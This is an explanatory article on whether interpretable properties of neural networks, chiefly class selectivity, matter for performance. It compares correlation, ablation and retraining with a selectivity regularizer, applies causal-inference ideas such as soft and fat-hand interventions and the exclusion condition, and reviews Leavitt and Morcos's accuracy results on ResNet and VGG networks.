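# Training a model to have more or less of an interpretable property as a causal test

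## Interpretable properties and three ways to ask whether they matter

An interpretable property of a neural network is a measurable feature of its internals that people can describe in plain terms. For example, a neuron may respond almost exclusively to one class of image, a network may have very few connections, or attention in a language model may follow the grammar of the sentence. Researchers have identified many such properties, but identifying one doesn't show whether it improves the network's performance, harms it or has no effect. Some researchers test this by training the network again with more or less of the property and comparing the results.

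One version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. A neuron in its fifth layer responds most strongly to pictures with beds in them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched that neuron off. Accuracy over all the classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. So the trained network uses its bed neuron for a few classes. But if training had never produced that neuron, AlexNet might have recognised bedrooms just as well by other means.

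### Units, losses and seeds

A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and outputs a number called its activation. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images until recently, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which control how much information each word receives from the other words in the text.

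Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures the network's error on the training examples. A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that rewards or penalises something other than error, such as large weights. The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, so comparing two ways of training requires several seeds for each.

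The outcome measured is usually accuracy on examples kept out of training. Some studies also measure corruption robustness (accuracy on inputs degraded by ordinary effects such as noise, blur or weather) or adversarial robustness (accuracy on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors).

The early disputes turned on class selectivity: how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience to measure it:

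$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation across all the other classes. The index ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.8. The index is imperfect because a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low.

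### Correlation, ablation and retraining

The easiest evidence to gather is correlational. Researchers measure the property in many networks and see whether it goes with performance. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then deleted more and more units from each network and recorded how fast accuracy fell. This tests how much a network relies on individual units, not how selective those units are. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the deletions better than the five that did worst. In a separate batch of 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to deletion and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the 200 networks also differed in learning rate, the size of the training steps, which the experimenters had varied to get both good and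 bad networks, so the learning rate could have produced both the accuracy and the resistance.

Network size can mislead in the same way. Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), reported that networks with more concept-selective units performed better on one dataset. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that those networks also differed in size and depth. If a fixed share of units is selective, a bigger network has more selective units and may be more accurate for other reasons.

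Ablation avoids this problem by intervening. The researcher takes one trained network, holds a unit's activation at a constant, leaves the weights elsewhere unchanged, and measures again. The choice of constant matters somewhat. Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found that it did slightly less damage than zeroing in a few fully connected networks.

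Interventions can also show that information readable from a network's activations does not contribute to its output, even when correlations suggest that it does. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction in the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B that encodes a person's year of birth. Ordinary regression found a direction from which they could read the year accurately. But when they copied that component of the activations from one person to another, the model's predicted decade of birth came no closer to the second person's, and the squared error stayed at 13.7. A regression with a penalty on large weights read the year less accurately, yet copying along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

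In the retraining approach, researchers change the loss, the data or the architecture so that training produces a network with more or less of the property, then compare it with networks trained in the ordinary way. Ablation shows whether an already trained network relies on the property to produce its output. Retraining can provide evidence about whether the property is necessary, meaning that no network of that kind can be trained to do as well without it, and whether it is beneficial, meaning that more of it improves the outcome when other things are equal.

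### The ablation disputes of 2018 and 2019

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three image classifiers. If the networks relied more on selective units, removing those units should have done more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. There was also no evidence that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

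They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. The ablations are not enough to establish harm, because a network can do without a unit that isn't harming it. They also based the suggestion on their finding that batch normalization, which standardises activations during training and usually improves accuracy, lowered selectivity.

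Zhou and colleagues replied that averaging over classes hides the damage from removing a unit. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. In the three AlexNet layers they plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. But for more than half the units in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Selectivity predicted the loss on the worst-hit class quite well, but not the overall loss.

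Noise alone will push at least one of the 365 classes down, so the drop in the worst-hit class may be due to chance. A control in the same study partly addresses this concern. When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, the worst-hit class dropped less than when they removed actual units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar pattern for sound. Removing neurons specific to classical music and jazz had a more targeted effect than removing random neurons, and recognition of country and pop improved.

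Amjad and colleagues showed that whether informative neurons matter more can depend on whether neurons are ranked across the whole network or within each layer. They trained small fully connected networks, with 35 to 50 seeds per setting, ranked the neurons by how informative each was about the class, and removed them cumulatively. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit-recognition network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, informative and selective neurons generally mattered more. First-layer neurons detect general features that all later computation depends on, though each carries little information about the class, while second-layer neurons are individually informative but duplicate one another. Pooling the layers therefore makes informative neurons look unimportant. This is an instance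 of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when the groups are merged. The layer-by-layer result was weaker in networks with batch normalization or a different activation function.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons in pre-transformer translation systems in two ways: by how well they predicted a linguistic property such as part of speech, and by how closely they matched a neuron in separately trained networks. Removing the top 50 neurons on the second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in order of their linguistic role had an effect between these two, which suggests that neurons with a describable role mattered, but less than those with close counterparts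 in other networks.

The finding about shared neurons also held in a transformer, a newer type of model. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that silencing 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in another model worsened its predictions far more than silencing the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

### What ablation cannot settle

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. They differed in whether they measured overall accuracy or accuracy on the worst class, whether they looked at one unit or many, and whether they considered all layers together or each alone. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, attribute much of the remaining disagreement to ablation itself.

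Redundancy is the most familiar problem with ablation. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons before classification failed, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. Removing them one at a time would have made each seem unimportant. Transformers compensate more actively. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a language model that must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Removing three attention heads that carry out this task changes the model's margin in favour of the correct name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. The backups appear idle in the intact model, so ordinary ablation underrates them too.

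Ablation also removes a unit that later layers adjusted to during training, without letting them readjust. An experiment by Dalvi and colleagues gives an idea of how much this can matter. They trained a simple classifier to read English parts of speech from a translation system's neurons, with 93.5% accuracy. When they silenced all but the lowest-ranked tenth of the neurons, accuracy fell to 15.8%, but retraining the classifier on that same tenth raised it to 80.6%. The top tenth gave 69.8% without retraining and 89.1% with it, so retraining shrank the gap between the two tenths from 54 points to less than 9. They retrained only the classifier and not the translation system, but the same lesson applies to a network, where the damage from suddenly removing a part is a poor estimate of what the network would lack if it had never had that part.

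For the same reason, ablation cannot show that a network had to learn a property, or that it would benefit from having more of it. Indirect changes to training do not settle these questions either. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training, both reduced the class-specific information in single units. Accuracy stayed about the same with batch normalization and fell by 2% with dropout. Both techniques change a great deal besides selectivity, so these results are weak evidence about whether selectivity matters.

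### The call for falsifiable hypotheses

The case for a more direct test was also part of a wider criticism of the field. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers relied too heavily on intuition and attractive visualizations, and too seldom stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their two cautionary examples concern single neurons and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image supposedly responsible for a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 that several saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the network's weights were replaced with random ones, so those maps could not be explaining what the network had learned.

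To show what they wanted instead, they made one claim more specific in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network) is too vague to be proved wrong. The prediction that such neurons exist can be tested, but confirming it would reveal little about what they do. It is better to predict that removing them lowers accuracy. It is better still to predict that accuracy on, for example, round objects falls in proportion to how selective the removed neurons were for curves. This prediction should come with a rival result that would count against single neurons, such as a larger fall in accuracy when one removes a direction spread across many units.

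Even the last of these is an ablation experiment, so it has the limits described above. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledged that ablation can't test some causal hypotheses, including whether selective solutions are necessary. They gave this as their reason for building a regularizer that raises or lowers class selectivity during training.

The field's standards have since become more explicit, though they still focus on the trained network. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the parts that an explanation names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether the finding holds when the seed changes. Their necessity score is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. The bed neuron would score 0.004 for overall accuracy. The score measures how much a trained network relies on a part, not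 whether another network could be trained to do without it. Barez and colleagues add that strict necessity is often hard to show even within one trained network, because many behaviours use several redundant pathways.

Passing such tests may not be enough to justify the causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on its identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the causal conclusion. Many reported an ablation effect or a similar score instead. Lin and Liu want authors to list these assumptions, stress-test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed.

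## The causal argument and its premises

Lin and Liu ask authors to state their assumptions, which is as important for retraining as for ablation. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a regularizer on class selectivity and concluded that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying images, and that it can impair performance. Saying that a property matters may mean that networks need it, that a trained network relies on it, or that more of it would improve performance, and each claim needs different evidence.

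### Necessary, relied on, beneficial

A single network that performs well without a property refutes the claim that networks of its design need that property to perform well. How the researcher produced the network and what else the regularizer changed don't matter, because the claim was that no such network could exist. A drop in accuracy when training suppresses the property is much weaker evidence. It only suggests that the property is necessary, because the regularizer may have lowered accuracy in another way, or a different training method might have found a good network without the property.

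How much such an experiment refutes depends on how far the property fell. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, so the network doesn't need its usual amount of selectivity. Cutting it to nearly zero lowered accuracy by about 2%, so the network can achieve most of its accuracy with almost no selectivity, though the last 2% might require some.

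Ablation directly tests whether the ordinary network relies on a property, because it intervenes on that network without retraining it. Retraining produces a different network, so its accuracy is at best indirect evidence of what the original relied on.

The claim that a property is beneficial is of the most practical interest and the hardest to support, because the researcher has to separate the property's contribution from everything else the regularizer did. Whether the property helps can also depend on how much of it the network has to begin with. When Leavitt and Morcos lowered selectivity by increasing amounts in an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose to a peak, returned to its ordinary level and then fell below it.

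Leavitt and Morcos listed three possible results of suppressing selectivity. Accuracy should rise if selectivity is harmful, fall if it is necessary for representing classes well, and stay the same if it is irrelevant or a by-product. But accuracy would also fall if selectivity were merely helpful, or if the regularizer itself did harm. It would also stay the same if a side effect of the regularizer offset the loss of a real benefit of selectivity.

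### Why "more of it hurts" does not mean "not sufficient"

The researchers also trained networks to be more selective. They expected that if selectivity were sufficient, increasing it would improve accuracy or leave it unchanged. Accuracy fell, so they concluded that selectivity is not sufficient.

In logic, A is sufficient for B if B holds whenever A does. A single case of A without B shows that A is not sufficient, but it doesn't show whether more of A raises or lowers B. Oxygen is not sufficient for a fire, because a room can be full of air without burning, but more oxygen makes a fire burn harder. Sufficiency also doesn't imply that more of A raises B. If everyone who attends a course passes the exam, attendance is sufficient for passing, even if each extra hour of it lowers the mark a little.

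It is also too easy to show that selectivity is insufficient for high accuracy, and doing so doesn't require a regularizer. If you scramble the connections from a trained classifier's last hidden layer to its outputs, the hidden units remain exactly as selective, but accuracy drops to about chance. The experiment added evidence about whether selectivity is beneficial, because training these networks to be more selective lowered their accuracy.

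### The causal diagram

A causal diagram of the experiment has three variables: the regularization strength, the amount of the property, and the network's performance. One arrow runs from strength to property, because the regularizer changes the property, and another runs from property to performance, which is the effect in dispute. A third arrow runs directly from strength to performance and represents every other way the regularizer affects performance, such as by shrinking the weights or drawing training away from the task. The researcher sets the strength and observes the performance, so the observed change combines any effect through the property with the regularizer's other effects.

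The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation around experiments: roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2023) uses a medical example to explain why "intervention" needs a careful definition. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but taking it produces a placebo effect, and they recover more often. The experimenter really did control who took the drug, and recovery really did follow, yet the drug was not the cause. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore set four conditions for an intervention on X that is meant to reveal its effect on Y:

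1. The intervention alone determines X, overriding X's usual causes.
2. It has no route to Y that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that brings about the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged.

Researchers set the regularization strength themselves, so outside factors normally don't influence it. This would no longer hold if, for instance, they penalized selectivity only in their larger networks, because network size also affects accuracy.

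This control over the strength is the main advantage over correlational studies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(y | x) for the distribution of y among cases where x is observed, and P(y | do(x)) for its distribution when an intervention sets x. Let x be the property and y the accuracy, and suppose the learning rate affects both but the property does not affect accuracy. Then P(y | x) varies with x, but P(y | do(x)) does not, because setting x breaks its link to the learning rate.

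A regularizer only partly determines x. It pushes selectivity down, but the data, the architecture and the seed still affect it. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call this a soft intervention. Their example is giving people an extra $10,000 a year, which raises their income but leaves it dependent on education and family background. A hard intervention would assign incomes at random. After a soft intervention, common causes can still produce correlations. Among networks trained at the same regularization strength, whatever makes some more selective may also make them more accurate. A correlation between selectivity and accuracy among these networks is therefore no better as causal evidence than any other correlation, so researchers should compare average results between strengths.

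The more serious danger is that the training may affect the outcome by a route other than the property. Scheines (2005), in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, calls interventions that affect more than their target "fat-hand". If the other route runs through something the researcher has measured, such as the size of the weights, the researcher may be able to allow for it by comparing networks that are alike in that respect. Scheines calls the problem "fatal to causal inference" when the intervention acts on the outcome directly.

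### The exclusion condition

Medical statisticians use the same reasoning when they cannot completely control a treatment. They look for an instrument, a variable that meets the three conditions given in *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* (2018). The instrument must affect the treatment (relevance), affect the outcome only through the treatment (exclusion), and share no causes with the outcome (exchangeability). Random assignment in a trial is the ideal example. In a retraining experiment, the regularization strength is the instrument and the property is the treatment.

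Only relevance can be checked directly, as *Bias due to participant overlap in two‐sample Mendelian randomization* (2016) points out. Researchers can measure whether the property moved, but they have to argue for exclusion. In medicine, they can often argue from the design of the trial. *Analysis approaches to address treatment nonadherence in pragmatic trials with point-treatment settings* (2022) explains that double-blind trials usually satisfy exclusion because neither patients nor doctors know who received the treatment. Exclusion can fail when the instrument is a doctor's prescribing preference, such as when the doctor gives flu vaccine only to patients already at higher risk of flu. Neural network training has no equivalent of blinding. The regularizer contributes to the weight updates throughout training, so a network cannot get the change in selectivity without the regularizer.

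### The arithmetic of a side effect

Let x be the property, y the performance and β the true effect of one unit of x on y. Let s be the side effect, meaning the change in y that the regularizer causes by other routes. If the effects are linear, then

$$\Delta y = \beta\,\Delta x + s$$

The naive estimate divides the observed change in performance by the change in the property:

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \beta + \frac{s}{\Delta x}$$

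Without a side effect, the ratio equals β. Scheines shows that in a linear model this holds even when the intervention is soft and x and y have an unmeasured common cause. With a side effect, the estimate is off by s/Δx. The same formula appears in *Common Methods for Performing Mendelian Randomization*, a guide to using inherited gene variants as instruments.

In a hypothetical case, a penalty lowers the property by 0.2 units, and each unit of the property lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the reduction raises accuracy by 1 point. The penalty raises accuracy by another point in a way that doesn't involve the property. A researcher who observes the total gain of 2 points and divides it by −0.2 will estimate an effect of −10 points per unit, twice the true effect.

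The error can be worse than a factor of two. If the property had no effect, the regularizer's side effect alone would produce the 1-point gain, and the estimate of −5 would make a harmless property look harmful. If the property were instead beneficial, at +5 points per unit, and the side effect were 2 points, lowering the property would lose 1 point while the side effect added 2. The researcher would again estimate −5, which has the wrong sign.

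Because the estimate is divided by the change in the property, a side effect distorts it more when that change is small. If the penalty in the first case had moved the property by only 0.05 and still had a side effect of 1 point, the gain would be 1.25 points and the estimate would be −25. A manipulation check should therefore report how far the property moved as well as whether it moved.

Varying the regularization strength may not expose the problem. If doubling the strength doubles both the change in the property and the side effect, the property falls by 0.4 and accuracy rises by 4 points, which gives −10 again. The points lie on a straight line with the wrong slope. Training the property both up and down can correct the estimate if the side effect is the same in both directions. If raising the property by 0.2 also had a side effect of +1 point, the property's harm would cancel it and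 accuracy would not change. The two runs would then differ by 2 points in accuracy for a difference of −0.4 in the property, which gives the correct −5. But a regularizer that rewards a property may well have different side effects from one that penalizes it.

More seeds don't help either, because they reduce only random error. *Assessing causal treatment effect estimation when using large observational datasets* (2019) reports simulations in which the instrument had a small direct effect on the outcome, and the estimates were still biased with 200,000 observations. When the direct effect was moderate, the instrumental method did worse than ordinary regression, and strong direct effects led to "precise but inaccurate effect estimates". Similarly, a retraining experiment with a large side effect can be more misleading than the correlation it was meant to improve on.

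A pair of equation systems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same structure as this experiment. With λ for the regularization strength, and U and V for all other influences, the first system is

$$x = a\lambda + U, \qquad y = b\lambda + \beta x + V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$y = (b + a\beta)\lambda + (\beta U + V)$$

In the invented case, with λ = 1, a is −0.2, b is 1 and β is −5, so the coefficient of λ is 2. The rewritten equation fits the measurements exactly as well as the original. Interpreted causally, however, it means that the regularizer raises accuracy by 2 points and the property has no effect on accuracy. To tell which causal interpretation is right, someone would have to change the property without also triggering the regularizer's other effects on accuracy.

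### The five premises

The argument from a change in performance to the claim that a property benefits or harms ordinary networks needs all five of these premises:

1. The measure captures the property. The main objection is that a network may keep the property in a form that the measure misses, for example by spreading selectivity across combinations of units.
2. The intervention moved the property. Training acts on the measure itself, so a changed score is what one would expect even if nothing else about the property changed. A manipulation check needs a different measurement.
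3. Nothing else that matters moved. Every regularizer works by changing weights, and the same weights affect many other features of the network.
4. The outcome measure captures what "matters" means. Average accuracy can stay the same while robustness, speed of learning or accuracy on a few classes gets worse.
5. The result holds for ordinarily trained networks. A network that trains under a penalty from the start may compensate by solving the task in another way.

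Premises 3 and 5 are not needed if the goal is only to refute the claim that the property is necessary, because a network that performs well without the property is a counterexample no matter how it was produced.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether their measure could be misleading. They recalculated selectivity with a second index that the penalty had not used, and it fell as well. They also searched for the combinations of units that responded most selectively. As the penalty grew, even the best combinations became less selective, so the networks had not simply moved selectivity from single units into combinations, where the index would miss it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective at every penalty strength. In those layers, which are close to the output, the penalty may have changed how the network distributed class information among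 its units more than it changed the amount of information.

They also cautioned that the result might not generalize, since they had studied only convolutional networks that classify images, and the findings might reflect peculiarities of the benchmark datasets. Woodward's theory gives a general reason for this caution. When effects are not linear, the effect of changing X on Y depends on the values of Y's other causes. An effect measured in one architecture on one dataset may therefore differ in size, or even in sign, in another architecture or on another dataset.

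### One score, several ways to change it

"The property moved" can also be ambiguous, because many properties summarize several underlying quantities. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this with a hypothetical study of cholesterol, in which LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but the researchers know only about total cholesterol. The effect of bringing the total to a medium level depends on how they do it. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL.

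A randomized trial of a single drug would produce one clear figure, but it would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart.

The selectivity index has the same ambiguity, even for a single unit. The earlier unit, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, scores 0.8. Training could lower its score to 0.5 by raising the weaker response to 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.6 between the preferred class and the rest, or by lowering the stronger response to 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Later layers would receive very different signals in the two cases, even though the score is the same. Averaging adds more ambiguity, because a network can reach a given mean by making every layer slightly less selective or by making a few layers much less selective and leaving the others unchanged.

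Researchers can check for this by producing the same change by several methods. In a second version of the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching the medium level gives a probability of 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. Leavitt and Morcos partly checked this by applying the regularizer to only the first three or only the last three layers, and they got qualitatively similar results. But all these versions penalised the same index, so they may have changed individual units in the same way.

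The same change can also have a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another. In the second cholesterol example, a different disease depends on HDL alone, so total cholesterol does not determine a patient's risk of it. Similarly, two networks with equally low selectivity might be equally accurate on clean photographs but differ in robustness.

### Changing a whole by changing its parts

Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology have found a reason to doubt that anyone can change a summary property without changing anything else. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the example of a mimosa, whose leaves move when certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. What the cells do makes up the movement, so nobody can change the movement without changing something in the cells. Anything that acts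 on the whole therefore also acts on at least one part, and Baumgartner and Gebharter prove that under Woodward's original definition it cannot count as an intervention on the whole with respect to that part.

Mean selectivity depends on activations in the same way. A regularizer can lower it only by changing how units respond, and later layers use those responses to classify the image. So the regularizer can always affect accuracy through the activations themselves, however carefully the researcher designs it.

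Woodward revised the definition in 2011 so that an intervention on X may now affect the outcome through the parts of X. A regularizer can therefore count as an intervention on selectivity if it affects accuracy only through the activations that make up selectivity. Dead units, smaller weights and other changes outside those activations still count as side effects.

The revision leaves results open to more than one interpretation. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that when every intervention on a whole also changes its parts, the resulting correlations fit two models, one in which the whole and the parts depend on each other and one in which the intervention simply affects both. Similarly, if accuracy rises after a selectivity penalty, the new activations may work better because they are less selective, or for some other reason, with the lower selectivity being incidental. To attribute the gain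 to lower selectivity, a researcher would need comparison networks whose activations changed about as much while their selectivity stayed the same.

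## Class selectivity: accuracy and robustness

Leavitt and Morcos did not train comparison networks of that kind, although one additional experiment, which used a different index, comes close. In their main experiment, they trained networks that differed only in how strongly the loss penalised or rewarded class selectivity. Penalising selectivity raised accuracy in some networks and slightly lowered it in others. In a second experiment, penalising selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary corruption but less robust to deliberate attack.

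### The index and the loss

Leavitt and Morcos used the selectivity index (SI) introduced earlier, (μ_max − μ_−max)/(μ_max + μ_−max). To get a unit's average for a class, they averaged its activation map into one number per image, then averaged those numbers over the images of the class. They added ε = 10⁻⁷ to the denominator to prevent division by zero when a unit is dead (never activates). The index measures selectivity for classes only, so a monosemantic neuron, which responds to one recognisable feature of any kind, may not score highly on it.

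Unlike many measures of selectivity, this one is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter it. That allowed the researchers to put it directly into the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the second term, μ_SI is the mean selectivity of the hidden units. Leavitt and Morcos averaged over the units within each layer and then over the layers, because later layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the mean. They left out the output layer because a classifier's outputs have to be selective.

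A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. At α = −1, the network's mean selectivity is added to its loss, so reducing selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the total loss as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

The formula also determines how the penalty acts on a unit. Ignoring ε, the derivatives of the index are

$$\frac{\partial SI}{\partial \mu_{max}} = \frac{2\mu_{-max}}{(\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max})^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial SI}{\partial \mu_{-max}} = \frac{-2\mu_{max}}{(\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max})^2}$$

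For a unit that averages 0.9 on its preferred class and 0.1 on the rest, the derivatives of the selectivity index with respect to these two responses are 0.2 and −1.8. A small increase in the weak response therefore lowers the index nine times as much as an equal decrease in the strong one. Penalizing selectivity mostly pushes such a unit to respond more to the classes it doesn't prefer, while rewarding it mostly pushes the unit to stop responding to them. Changing the sign of α therefore does more than reverse the intervention, and the side effects may differ.

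### Accuracy in four networks

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The ResNets are residual networks, in which shortcuts carry activations past groups of layers, and the number in each name is its number of layers. VGG16 is an older design without shortcuts. Leavitt and Morcos used 20 random seeds for every value of α, except with ResNet50, for which they used five.

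In ResNet18, ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. A penalty of α = −1 cut selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%, the highest found. Every penalty from −0.1 to −2.5 produced a statistically significant gain, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular value of α. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back at its ordinary level. Once selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy kept falling.

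Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, α = 0.1, and by α = 5 accuracy had fallen to about 25%. At a strength of 2, the penalised networks were 6 percentage points more accurate than the rewarded ones. ResNet50 showed the same pattern, and penalising selectivity raised its accuracy by more than one point.

On CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity did not improve either network's accuracy, and rewarding it lowered accuracy in both. ResNet20 started with a mean selectivity of 0.22, and its accuracy did not drop significantly until selectivity had fallen to 0.07. In VGG16, even the weakest penalty lowered accuracy significantly, but the losses were small. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point when selectivity was cut fivefold and by about one point when it was cut tenfold.

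The table shows each change in accuracy divided by the change in selectivity, which is the naive estimate of the property's effect. Leavitt and Morcos reported the factors by which selectivity fell in the CIFAR-10 networks, and the final selectivities for those networks are calculated from these factors.

| Network | Mean selectivity | Change in accuracy (points) | Naive slope (points per unit of selectivity) |
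|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.03 | −15.6 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.12 | about 0 | about 0 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 to 0.07 | −0.5 | about +2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 to 0.03 | about −1 | about +3 |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 to 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 to 0.01 | about −2 | about +10 |

### No single effect of selectivity

Random variation between seeds can't explain the slope of −15.6, because the gain of 2.03 points is about nine times the combined uncertainty of the two accuracies. But the slope describes only one part of the range. When selectivity falls from 0.22 to 0.12, accuracy falls by the same 2.03 points, a slope of about +20, so accuracy has no net change over the whole range.

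At least three explanations fit these figures. First, selectivity may have a best level, near 0.22 for this network and dataset, and do harm above or below it. Second, selectivity may be harmful at every level, at a constant 15.6 points per unit, while the regularizer does separate damage that grows with its strength. At α = −3, reducing selectivity from 0.35 to 0.12 would then add 3.6 points, and the regularizer's damage would take away the same amount. Third, selectivity may have no effect. Many regularizers help a network at moderate strength and harm it when they are too strong, and this one might do so for reasons unrelated to selectivity.

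Leavitt and Morcos suggested that VGG16 may have reacted differently from ResNet20 because it is naturally more selective. But the penalty helped ResNet18, which has the same natural selectivity as VGG16 (0.35), so natural selectivity can't be the whole explanation, although ResNet18 and VGG16 also differ in design and training data.

ResNet18 matched its usual accuracy with a third of its usual selectivity, which still contradicts the claim that networks need their usual selectivity. The claim that lower selectivity helps has much weaker support, because it rests on a gain in two related networks on one dataset and on the assumption that the regularizer produced that gain by lowering selectivity.

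### Other ways the regularizer could affect accuracy

Leavitt and Morcos looked for several side effects, mostly of rewarding selectivity. In ResNet20, stronger rewards produced more dead units. This fits the derivatives above, since a unit pushed to stop responding to most classes can end up responding to none. A standard unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and once it does this for every training image, it receives no further updates and can't recover. Having many dead units makes a network effectively smaller, which might explain its lower accuracy.

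To test whether dead units caused the loss in accuracy, they replaced the units with "leaky" ones, which keep a small response to negative inputs. The dead units disappeared at every setting, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. In ResNet18, dead units never exceeded 3% even under extreme rewards, so they couldn't have caused its losses either.

A unit can also have high class selectivity because it is inactive for almost every image. But at α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 were still active for over 80% of images, and accuracy had already fallen by 5 points. In ResNet18, more than a tenth of units were inactive for at least half the images only when α was 10 or higher, well above the level at which accuracy fell.

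A third possibility was that the reward locked each unit into the class it preferred at the start. Nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once, which is evidence against a complete lock. Leavitt and Morcos also introduced the regularizer gradually over the first five passes through the training data, which slightly reduced the damage. They accepted that part of the damage comes from the regularizer forcing networks into poor solutions early in training. This is a side effect in the sense used here, because it depends on when the regularizer acts as well as on how selective the final network is. Selective units may also have a special role then, as Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues argue in *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (2023).

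The regularizer also slowed training. Ordinary ResNet18 networks reached 95% of their best accuracy after about 35 passes through the data. With α between −2 and 1, this took up to 51 passes, and stronger settings often took longer or gave erratic results. Every ResNet18 run ended after 90 passes, so some of the accuracy lost at strong settings may be due to too little training or an unsuitable learning rate.

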